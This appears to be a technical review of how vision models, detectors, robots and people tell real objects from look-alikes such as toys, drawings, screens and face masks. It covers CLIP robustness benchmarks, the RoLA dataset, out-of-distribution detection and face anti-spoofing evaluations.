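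An improvement on one of these benchmarks need not carry over to another. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* trained the two CLIP models for five more rounds on Conceptual 12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, using three different loss functions. With all three, the smaller model's (ViT-B/32) accuracy rose from 59.6% to between 60.7% and 61.8% on ImageNet, and from 67.0% to between 68.3% and 69.4% on ImageNet-R, but fell from 43.4% to about 42% on ObjectNet. The larger model (ViT-B/16) gained about 3 points on ImageNet-R but lost more than 3 on ObjectNet, where its accuracy fell from 54.7% to about 51%.

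The decline occurred with every loss function, so the new training images are the most likely cause. Captioned web pictures include many drawings but perhaps few household objects lying on their sides. A developer who tested the model only on ImageNet and ImageNet-R would have concluded that the extra training had made it more robust.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a photograph when something moves in front of it. Every photograph from one camera has nearly the same background, so a classifier can easily learn to rely on the background instead of the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on photographs from some cameras and tested them on new photographs from the same cameras and from others. The error rate was about 19% at familiar places and 41% at new ones. With photographs cropped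 to show only the animal, the error rates were about 8% and 20%.

Cropping more than halved the errors in both cases, but the error rate at new places remained more than twice as high. The background therefore can't explain the whole gap, and differences in light and camera angle may account for some of the rest.

The WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues includes a larger test, with photographs from more than 300 wildlife cameras. With ordinary training, accuracy fell only from about 76% at familiar places to 72% at new ones. Because a few common species and empty frames make up most of the photographs and largely determine overall accuracy, Koh and colleagues use the macro F1 score. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the classifier identifies correctly with the share of photographs given that species' label that actually show it. The macro score averages these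 results, giving every species the same weight. It fell from 47 out of 100 at familiar places to 31 at new ones, so performance on rare species dropped far more than the change in accuracy suggests.

### Effective robustness

Classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually also more accurate under new conditions, so a higher score on ObjectNet may simply come from a better classifier. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate the two. They used 78 standard models trained on ImageNet to determine what accuracy on a shifted test to expect from a given accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds this expectation:

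$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary ImageNet photographs, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is the expected accuracy. Taori and colleagues find $\beta$ by converting both accuracies to log odds and fitting a straight line, which keeps the expected accuracy between 0 and 100%.

Suppose that, according to the line, the shift lowers the log odds by 1. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has log odds of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so its expected log odds on the shifted test are 0.39, which corresponds to 59.5% accuracy. If it scores 75%, its effective robustness is 15.5 points. For a second model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 76.8%. If that model scores 76% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is −0.8 points. The second model is more accurate on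 both tests, but only the first scores higher on the shifted test than the line predicts.

The line fitted the standard models closely on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods meant to increase robustness did not lift a model above the line. Robustness to simulated changes, such as those in ImageNet-C, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to real ones. Only training on more varied images helped on several kinds of real shift, and it did not always work. Some models trained on much more data were 1 or 2 points above the line, but one trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

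A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

CLIP models are much further above the line. One that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained in 2023 scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. The trend among ImageNet classifiers predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with that ImageNet score, so its effective robustness was about 31 points.

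Effective robustness is not entirely fair to models that train on ImageNet, however. Adding ImageNet's training images to a collection of 200 million web images raised a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%, while its ObjectNet accuracy hardly changed (44.8% before and 44.0% after). Because the ObjectNet score predicted by the line rises with ImageNet accuracy, the model's effective robustness fell by several points, although it recognised household objects about as well as before. Part of the original CLIP models' advantage may arise for the same reason, since ImageNet, like ObjectNet, was new to them.

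### Near copies of the test images

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work by Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness mainly to which images it learned from, and found that its use of texts, its loss function and the number of images mattered little. This leaves open whether the images help by teaching features that work under any conditions or simply by resembling the test images.

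LAION-400M, an open collection of web images used to train CLIP models, contains near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a near copy in its training set, but 35% of those with no similar image there.

To measure the effect, the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closest images and trained CLIP again.

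1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings.
2. Remove every LAION image that resembles the test image more than that one does.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images, together with ImageNet's own.

Near copies account for a few points of accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and almost none on ObjectNet. Removing them for ImageNet-Sketch took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ObjectNet, the method removed only about 266,000 images, and accuracy went from 44.0% to 43.7%.

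### Training without renditions

The procedure removed a sketch of a dog if the test contained a similar one, but it left sketches of other things. A model can learn from those how pencil lines represent edges and fur, then use this to recognize sketched dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the removal, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

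The researchers therefore tried to remove renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest. They set the thresholds so strictly that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural or as renditions were classified correctly, and left out the doubtful ones. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because some supposed renditions were ordinary photographs. Then they trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, varying the mix of natural images and renditions.

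| Training images | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 16 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about 1 point. Both models were trained on the same number of images with the same loss function, so this is strong evidence that CLIP recognises drawings and paintings largely because it was trained on them.

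Some ability carries over from natural images to renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing among hundreds of categories, and models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The relative loss from leaving out renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this loss to persist at larger scales, which is plausible, but the largest Perception Encoder was trained on nearly 100 times as many images as their largest model, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that size.

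On benchmarks of ordinary photographs (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), however, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all kinds of LAION images. Renditions therefore do not explain why CLIP copes better with unusual angles and rooms. The variety of its natural photographs probably does, but here too CLIP could have seen similar views in training, since web photographs include some chairs on their backs. A comparable experiment would have to remove all photographs taken from unusual angles before training, and these are much harder to define than drawings.

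The choice of training images accounts for most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but the training procedure also affects accuracy on photographs of real objects. Bolya and colleagues kept the training images fixed and changed the procedure step by step. Larger batches, a different optimiser, a higher final resolution, two changes to the network and stronger random alterations of the images together added 5.7 points to the average over ImageNet and the five other tests in the table of scores. The random alterations, which were cropping, brightness changes and mirroring, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet by themselves. Fine-tuning the largest model on videos then raised its ObjectNet accuracy from 87.1% to 88.2%, perhaps because videos show objects from several sides.

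### What failing on renditions means

The CLIP model trained only on natural images misclassified 82% of renditions. It had not learned to reject them, and when it failed on a drawing of a dog, for example, it named another category.

The classifiers that sorted the LAION images come closer to detecting look-alikes. They are built on CLIP and can separate many renditions from photographs. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Under this rule, a sharp photograph of a printed cat photograph and a high-quality computer rendering would both count as natural.

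## Tests with toys, statues, drawings and photographs of objects

A sharp photograph of a stuffed cat shows a lot of fine texture, so a classifier that uses texture to sort photographs from renditions would probably accept the toy as natural. The toy also has pointed ears, whiskers, a tail and stripes in the right places. It lacks less conspicuous features, such as a moist nose, loose hairs of uneven length, skin that folds when the animal sits, and pupils that narrow in bright light. It may also have features that no cat has, such as a seam along the belly, a stitched mouth or a washing label.

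Training on category labels does little to teach a classifier these differences. Suppose a moist nose is visible in 60% of the cat photographs in a training set and in 60% of the dog photographs. The nose then doesn't help tell cats from dogs, so using it does not lower the loss. The shape of the ears and face does help, but toy makers copy those features. A moist nose also distinguishes cats from cars, but so does nearly everything else about a cat. ImageNet has a category for teddy bears but none for toy cats, so training on it rarely penalises a classifier for calling a toy cat a cat.

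### CLIP on real objects and look-alikes

CLIP might have learned to distinguish real objects from look-alikes through the texts that accompanied its training images. To test this, Cohen and colleagues built RoLA, short for "Real or Lookalike", a dataset of about 500 images of real objects and 700 of look-alikes from search engines and public image collections. It covers 12 kinds of animal, including cats, dogs and scorpions, as well as bikes, cars, houses and aeroplanes. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and examples of pareidolia, in which people see a familiar shape in something unrelated, such as a face in wood grain.

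The program receives the category in advance and only has to label each image "real" or "look-alike". Since 700 of the 1,200 images are look-alikes, a program that labels every image "look-alike" is right 58% of the time.

A small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, reached 81% accuracy with the best pair of prompts, "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat" (with the category name changed as needed). Keeping the "real" prompt but changing the other to "An artificial cat" lowered accuracy to 74%, and changing it to "A photo of a cat pareidolia" lowered accuracy to 59%, barely better than always giving the same answer. Cohen and colleagues also tried a single prompt, accepting or rejecting each image according to how well it matched. The best "real" prompt reached 69%, and no look-alike prompt did better than 58%.

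### A direction from real to look-alike

The embeddings contain more information than these prompts extract. For each category $i$, Cohen and colleagues computed the average embedding of the look-alikes, $\mathbf{a}_i$, and that of the real objects, $\mathbf{r}_i$, and took the difference. To test category $k$, they averaged the differences for the other 15 categories:

$$\mathbf{v}_k = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i \neq k} (\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{r}_i)$$

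The result, $\mathbf{v}_k$, is a direction in the embedding space that points from real objects to look-alikes. An image counts as a look-alike if the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction is at least 0.22.

Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 512. Real dogs average (0.9, 0.2) and toy dogs (0.8, 0.6), a difference of (−0.1, 0.4). Real horses average (0.5, 0.3) and toy horses (0.6, 0.7), a difference of (0.1, 0.4). The average of the two differences, (0, 0.4), gives the direction from real animals to toys. A live cat at (0.8, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction and is classified as real. A toy cat at (0.7, 0.5) scores 0.58 and is classified as a look-alike. A very lifelike toy cat at (0.8, 0.15) scores only 0.18, so the program misclassifies it as real.

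On RoLA, the direction alone classified 88% of the images correctly. Cohen and colleagues also combined it with a prompt. The new embedding is $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{p} \pm \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_k$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the prompt's embedding, $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1, and the sign depends on the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy on RoLA |
|---|---|
| Always answering "look-alike" | 58% |
| One prompt | 69% |
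| Two prompts | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| Two prompts and the direction | 94% |
| One prompt and the direction | about 95% |

The direction for cats used no images of cats, so CLIP must represent toy-like or drawn objects similarly across categories as different as alligators and aeroplanes. As with Waterbirds, the embedding contained useful information that standard use of the model left out.

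### How far the 95% can be trusted

Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and step sizes on the same images they used for testing, and report the best accuracy. With 1,200 images, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and choosing the best of many similar settings might raise the reported accuracy by a point or two. That is much less than the 14-point gain over the best pair of prompts.

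Misprints make the result harder to repeat. The step size for the best pair of prompts is 0.4 in one table and 0.04 in another. The printed rule for a single prompt adds the look-alike direction to the "real" prompt and then labels high-scoring images as real objects, which would reverse the labels.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which images the program got wrong. At 95% accuracy, the program makes about 60 errors. If they were all on real objects, it would reject 12% of them, and a pet door would lock out the cat about one time in eight. If they were all on look-alikes, it would accept about 9% of them. The paper gives no accuracy for each type of look-alike, although a pencil sketch is surely easier to detect than a realistic stuffed cat. If 200 of the look-alikes were lifelike toys and statues, and the program made all its errors on them, it would accept 30% of the look-alikes that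 matter most for a pet door.

In these tests too, classifiers may rely on the background. Cohen and colleagues varied the material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting of the objects, but do not mention varying the backgrounds. Shops often photograph toys against plain white, while photographs of live animals usually show grass or a room. A captioning program described one of the look-alikes as a "3d rendering of a chameleon on a white background". Swapping the backgrounds of real objects and look-alikes, as the ImageNet-9 researchers did with ordinary objects, would show how much of the accuracy depends on the background.

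The study classified the images only with ViT-B/32, which dates from 2021 and is much weaker than current CLIP-style models. It also shrinks each photograph to 224 pixels across, which removes much of the difference between plush and fur. A newer model might do considerably better on the same images.

### Searching for real objects

In a further test, Cohen and colleagues searched Conceptual 12M, which is separate from RoLA, for each category. Paid workers then judged whether each of the five best matches showed a real object, a look-alike or something else. When the prompt was only the category's name, 23% of the results showed real objects of that category. Prompts such as "A photo of a real cat" raised this to 66%, and shifting these prompts away from look-alikes raised it to 83%. Searches for look-alikes also improved, but none exceeded 72%.

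This is better evidence that the direction works beyond one small collection, particularly since the researchers chose the step size on separate images. But searching is an easier task than controlling a pet door, because a search returns only the five best matches out of millions and can leave out every doubtful case, while a pet door has to open or stay shut for whatever stands in front of it.

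Large shifts sometimes changed the animal, and the workers disagreed most about similar species such as cats and tigers. Shifting can also make a description false. When Cohen and colleagues moved the embedding of a photograph of a live cat towards look-alikes, the captioning program described the cat as ceramic. The change in wording confirms what the direction represents.

### Would a detector of unfamiliar images flag the toy?

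The direction requires hundreds of labelled look-alikes. Out-of-distribution detectors need none, because they flag any image that seems unlike a classifier's training images. If toy cats are rare in the training set, such a detector might flag an image of one.

The simplest of these detectors flags an image when the classifier's highest probability is low. A classifier usually computes probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each category's score and dividing by the total. Suppose there are only two categories, and a live cat scores 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", while a toy scores 3 and 0. The difference is 3 in both cases, so both images get the same probability of being a cat:

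$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{5}} = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{0}} \approx 0.95$$

The simplest detector therefore treats them alike. A detector that uses the highest raw score compares 8 with 3, so it could flag the toy.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested nine detectors of unfamiliar images on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They collected 31,807 photographs that resembled ImageNet's but came from 637 categories the networks had not learned. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random image from a known category as more familiar than a random image from a new one. Guessing gives 50%. With ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known images, the simplest detector scored 79.8% and the best 80.7%.

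When the known images were renditions from ImageNet-R, all nine detectors scored between 35.0% and 48.0%. They tended to rate a painting or toy of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of something the network had never learned. The detectors thus react more to a change of style than of category.

Results on ImageNet-R may not show whether a detector of unfamiliar images would work in a pet door, because the dataset combines toys with paintings and sketches, and a photograph of a plush cat is much closer in style to an ordinary photograph than a sketch is. These detectors also react to harmless changes. Yang and colleagues took a photograph of an ostrich that three detectors had rated as more familiar than 99% of the images from new categories, and zoomed in on the bird. The classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but two of the detectors rated the zoomed image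 as more familiar than only about 61% of the images from new categories. A pet door that used such a detector might reject a real cat that came close to the camera.

Part of the detectors' response to an image does not depend on what the network has learned. No image should be more familiar than any other to a network with random weights, yet on such networks the detectors rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

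Better detectors of this kind would not necessarily solve the problem, because researchers define the task as finding either new categories or the classifier's mistakes. A toy cat counts as a member of a known category, and "cat" is the correct answer for it on ImageNet-R, so a perfect detector under either definition would accept a toy cat that the classifier labels "cat".

### A robot that reaches for a picture

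RoLA's look-alikes do not appear to include photographs of prints or screens. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PointVLA*, tested a two-armed robot that had learned to take laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt and pack it into a box. They replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it. From the side, the screen looks quite different from a bottle, but from the camera above the belt the two look much the same.

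Two control programs that work from flat images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, made the robot reach for the picture of the detergent bottle. With DexVLA, the robot kept reaching after each failed grasp because the image still showed detergent. With a third program, PointVLA, the robot did not reach for the picture. PointVLA is DexVLA with an added input from a depth camera, which measures the positions of points in three dimensions. A small network converts these points into an embedding, which the program adds at five of the 32 stages that compute the robot's movements. The points showed that the space where the bottle appeared to be was empty.

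Another experiment supports this explanation. Li and colleagues trained the programs to pick up bread from a foam layer 3 mm thick, then tested them on one 52 mm thick. The programs that used only flat images pushed down towards the old height and failed, while PointVLA adjusted its grip and succeeded. It had evidently learned to use measured height, not just to avoid screens.

The paper's text describes how each program reacted to the screen but doesn't give the number of trials. The researchers ran each program 11 times in the ordinary packing task, so the number was probably small. Even if PointVLA ignored the screen in 11 out of 11 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence). PointVLA probably didn't leave the screen alone just because it seldom moved, since it and DexVLA each completed at least one of the five steps in 9 of 11 trials of the ordinary task.

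The robot also had a camera on each wrist, so DexVLA could in principle have detected the screen by comparing 2D images taken from different positions. It apparently had not learned to do this, perhaps because its training did not require it. PointVLA's advantage is limited to flat look-alikes and would not help it tell a full bottle from an empty one of the same shape.

### Infants and pictures

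Infants seem to make the same mistake as DexVLA. *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* reports four studies in which nine-month-olds touched pictured objects as if they were real and tried to pick them up off the page. Infants in both the United States and the Ivory Coast did this. By 19 months, they pointed at the pictures instead. According to the paper, nine-month-olds can already see the difference between an object and a picture but have not yet learned what a picture is.

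In *A Picture You Can Handle*, Ziemer and Snyder (2016) compared infants' reactions to real toys, photographs of toys and images of toys on a tablet. They placed all three under a clear plastic sheet so that the infants could not tell them apart by touch. The 20 infants, aged 7 to 10 months, made grasping movements in 38% of the trials with toys, 12% with photographs and 7% with the tablet. The infants therefore treated the flat images differently from the toys.

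Ziemer and Snyder also cite earlier research in which infants held their hands lower when reaching for a photograph than for an object, and showed little surprise when they could not pick up an image. Grasping at a picture may therefore be a way of exploring it. These infants had an advantage over any program given a single photograph, because they used both eyes and could move their heads.

### Faces in wood grain

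People also have to judge photographs without depth. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people photographs of 32 human faces, 32 objects in which people tend to see a face, and 32 similar objects in which they don't. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds while sensors recorded the magnetic fields from brain activity. The researchers then trained a program to tell from the recordings which kind of image a person was seeing, and tested it on recordings for other images.

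The program was best at separating accidental faces from ordinary objects about 160 milliseconds after the image appeared. Its accuracy for human faces peaked at the same time and again at about 260 milliseconds. By about 250 milliseconds, the brain's response to an accidental face resembled its response to an ordinary object. The brain seems to react quickly to anything like a face and to correct itself about a tenth of a second later. Participants were asked only whether each picture was tilted, so the correction did not depend on a question about faces.

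However, the human faces in this experiment were also shown as photographs, so the timing shows how quickly the brain separates faces from objects, but not how people tell a person from a photograph of one.

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, gave six models a similar test. The main comparison used 400 accidental faces that people had read as an animal, a cartoon or something else non-human. For each one, the models chose between a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face and none of these. They also answered the same question about three controls from each photograph: a piece of the background, the face region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the region's average colour. The table shows how often each model chose "human".

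| Model | Accidental face | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Vision transformer without text | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL scored similarly on the accidental faces, but the controls show that they did so for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" much less often once the face was gone. Qwen2-VL chose it for every patch of plain colour and even when given no image. SmolVLM rarely chose "human" for accidental faces but did so for nearly all photographs of real faces, so it came closest to how people read these images.

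The answers also depended heavily on wording. LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" for 11% of the accidental faces when the question listed only the category names, without describing them as kinds of face. It chose "human" for 96% when the question mentioned a possible face-like pattern and widened the human category to include such patterns. For CLIP, Chen and colleagues replaced "none of the above" with concrete descriptions, such as a texture that is not a face, and used several texts for each category. Both CLIP models then chose "human" more often for accidental faces than for any of the controls. CLIP can only pick the best match among the texts it is given, which may also be why its accuracy on RoLA depended so much on the look-alike prompt.

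Choosing "human" here meant "a human face", so these errors do not show that a model believed a person was present.

### Larger multimodal models

No research paper seems to have tested the leading multimodal models of 2026 on real objects alongside toys, prints and screen images of the same objects. The three models that answered in words in the test by Chen and colleagues have only about 2 to 7 billion weights, and much larger models may behave differently.

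Optical illusions offer some indirect evidence about larger models, though the models tested are from an earlier generation. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 how a figure looks and how it really is. In one illusion, two red circles are the same size, but the black circles around them make the left one look bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 illusions (75%), compared with 62.5% for people.

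The researchers then altered the figures so that appearance and reality agreed, for example by making the left circle actually bigger. GPT-4o had answered 21 of the illusions correctly, but it got both questions right on the altered versions of only 3 of them. Claude 3.5 got none of its 17 right, and people got all of theirs right. In most cases, the models still gave the answer that fits the well-known illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what they had learned about illusions instead of on the image.

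A test with toy cats could be misleading if a model can score well by using the background to separate toys from live animals. The test would therefore need live cats on shop shelves and toy cats in gardens, as well as prints and screens that fill the frame.

Free-text answers also need careful scoring, because the answer "a picture of a cat" mentions a cat without claiming that one is there. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) uses GPT-4o to sort such mentions into classes, including one for depicted objects and one for hedged answers such as "what appears to be a dog". Its examples of depictions are signs, pictures, logos, text and symbols, so a stuffed cat would probably need its own rule.

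## Laboratory tests of detectors for photographs, screens and masks of faces

Faces are the best-studied case of telling a real object from a look-alike, mainly because money depends on it. Payment apps, identity checks and door locks recognise people by their faces, so someone who presents a convincing picture of another person may get into that person's account or building. Researchers also have far more labelled examples of fake faces than of toy cats. Since about 2012, laboratories have used the same kinds of camera to film volunteers and to film prints, screens and masks of faces, and have labelled every clip.

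Four collections from 2012 to 2017 still serve as the standard test. According to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026), MSU-MFSD contains prints and videos replayed on a phone and a tablet, CASIA-FASD contains photographs and replays in varying light, and Replay-Attack contains prints and replays from one fixed set-up. OULU-NPU has the most varied cameras, from six phones. With up to 20 frames from each video, the four collections provide 37,995 training images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. The 599 frames of real faces in the MSU-MFSD test set come from only about 30 videos, so one more misjudged video raises the BPCER by about 3 percentage points.

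Newer collections are larger. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MS-MFAD* that CelebA-Spoof, from 2020, has 625,537 images of 10,177 people and covers 11 types of spoof.

### What the detectors measure

Passive spoof detection analyzes an image or clip a camera has already taken. Active detection controls the capture, for example by flashing the phone's screen at the face, or asks the user to do something, such as turn their head. Most laboratory tests use stored images and clips, so they cover passive methods.

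The earliest detectors looked for the fine texture of paper and screens. A popular filter, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If the pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours, read clockwise, have 120, 110, 105, 90, 80, 85, 95 and 102, the pattern is 11100001. Adding 20 to the brightness of every pixel does not change the pattern. The detector counts how often each pattern occurs, and a classifier learns which counts go with spoofs. The version in *Enhance the Motion Cues for Face Anti-Spoofing using CNN-LSTM Architecture* (2019) reduces each frame to 59 numbers and averages the classifier's probabilities over all frames of a clip.

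Frequency filters represent the image as a sum of waves. The detail in skin covers many frequencies, while a regular pattern such as moiré produces sharp peaks at a few.

Later detectors use neural networks, some of which learn to predict depth. *Enhancing Mobile Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) describes an active method that uses the phone's screen as a flash. Its network learns to output a 64 × 64 map of depth values for each face. For a real face, the correct map comes from a program that estimates the shape of faces, and its values range from 0 to 1. For a spoof, every value in the correct map is 0.5, as if the face were flat. The network learns which details of an image usually go with a solid face, rather than measuring depth as a second lens would, so it can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. A flat map is also wrong for a mask. DeepPixBiS, a widely used detector, does not use depth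 values and learns to output 1 at every position of a real face and 0 at every position of a spoof.

Masks have the shape of a face, so some methods look for a pulse instead of relying on shape. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and darkens it slightly, most visibly in green light. The change is usually less than one brightness level out of 255, while the noise in a single pixel may be 2 levels. Averaging 10,000 skin pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of 100, to 0.02 levels, which can make the pulse detectable. At 72 beats per minute and 30 frames per second, the brightness should rise and fall once every 25 frames. A mask hides most of this signal, but a replayed video may still contain it, so the method suits masks better than screens. It also needs several seconds of steady video. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass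 Capture* (2026) cites a pulse method built for masks, although the movement of a head-worn camera must make the signal harder to recover.

Another group of methods trains on several collections at once and aims to keep only the features common to all of them. In one design, a second network is trained to predict from the first network's embedding which collection an image came from, while the first is trained to detect spoofs and make that prediction as hard as possible. This makes the first network less likely to rely on details of one camera or room. But if only one collection contains masks, the features of masks also identify that collection, and the training may remove them.

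The most recent detectors start from models already trained on large numbers of web images. FLIP (2023) adapts CLIP by matching each face with descriptions of real and spoofed faces. I-FAS (2025) uses a multimodal language model that gives a verdict and a one-sentence explanation.

### Why a detector that works at home fails elsewhere

A detector can learn incidental features of a collection that happen to separate its real faces from its spoofs. If a laboratory made all its prints on one printer that adds a slight red tint, the tint identifies every spoof in both the training set and the test set. The detector may then classify a real person under a warm lamp as a print, and a print from a better printer as a real person. Researchers expose such shortcuts with a cross-dataset test, in which they train on one collection and test on another made in different rooms with different cameras and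 printers.

Detectors make far more errors on collections they were not trained on. Lorenz and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS on MSU-MFSD and measured an ACER of 7.9% on that collection's test set, but between 36.5% and 49.7% on three other collections. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a similar increase for an ordinary ResNet in *FAS-R1*. Its HTER was 2.3% when the training and test images came from the same three collections. When they trained it on two of the collections and tested it on the third, the HTER was 50.0%, 49.2% or 29.8%, depending on which collection they left out.

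The 2.3% probably makes the ResNet look better than it is. Wang and colleagues split the collections into training and test sets image by image, so pictures of the same person, and perhaps neighbouring frames of one video, could appear in both. A network can do well on such a test by memorising people and rooms from the training images.

A detector with an error rate of 50% may still be able to tell real faces from spoofs. Suppose it gives real faces a score of 0.7 and spoofs 0.3, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. A noisier camera then lowers every score by 0.3, so real faces get 0.4 and spoofs 0. The detector now rejects everybody, which gives a BPCER of 100%, an APCER of zero and an ACER, the average of the two, of 50%. A threshold of 0.2 would still separate real faces from spoofs perfectly, and moving a threshold is much easier than training a new detector.

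In a common and less demanding version of the cross-dataset test, researchers train on three of the four old collections and test on the fourth, as *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) explains. Error rates on this test have fallen quickly. *From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten image-only methods from 2022 to 2024 with average HTERs between 6.5% and 12.9%. FLIP reached 3.0% and I-FAS 1.3%.

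### TAR-FAS: a language model that uses image filters

Multimodal language models tend to detect a hand holding a photograph more readily than the grain of the paper. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published TAR-FAS, which tries to correct this by letting such a model call older texture and frequency filters as tools.

1. The model looks at a face and gives a quick verdict on whether the photo shows a real person.
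2. A second prompt tells it to re-examine the image. It writes down what it wants to check and names a tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as a new image. The tools are a zoom, local binary patterns, two frequency filters, an edge detector and a filter that summarises the directions of edges.
4. The model examines the result. It can call further tools, up to three in all, before it gives a final verdict.

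The underlying model is InternVL3, which has 8 billion weights and is freely available. Its training had three stages. It first learned to classify faces and describe them briefly. It then learned the format for calling tools from about 16,000 worked examples. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produced eight responses to each image, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score was

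$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{quick}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{final}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{tools}}$$

The first two terms reward a correct quick verdict and a correct final verdict, and penalize a wrong format. The third rewards using different tools, but only if the final verdict is correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained TAR-FAS on CelebA-Spoof alone and tested it on 11 other collections. Its average HTER was 7.5%, compared with 11.3% for I-FAS and 18.7% for FLIP under the same conditions. Results varied widely between collections.

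| Test collection | I-FAS | TAR-FAS |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| CASIA-SURF-3DMask | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| HKBU-MARs-V1+ | 18.6% | 3.5% |
| Rose-Youtu | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| MSU-MFSD | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Replay-Attack | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| SiW | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| WMCA | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| SiW-Mv2 | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| OULU-NPU | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| HiFiMask | 28.2% | 18.0% |

About 96% of TAR-FAS's improvement over I-FAS comes from four collections: WMCA, which includes masks, and the three devoted to masks (CASIA-SURF-3DMask, HKBU-MARs-V1+ and HiFiMask). On the other seven, the two detectors perform about equally well on average, though I-FAS is clearly better on SiW. Even after the improvement, TAR-FAS does worst on HiFiMask, whose masks are the most realistic.

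The perfect score on CASIA-FASD is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it seems. In the example spoof that Zhang and colleagues print from this collection, a man is visibly holding up a picture of himself, and the model bases its verdict on the hand. Even without any filters, I-FAS was wrong only 1.1% of the time on CASIA-FASD.

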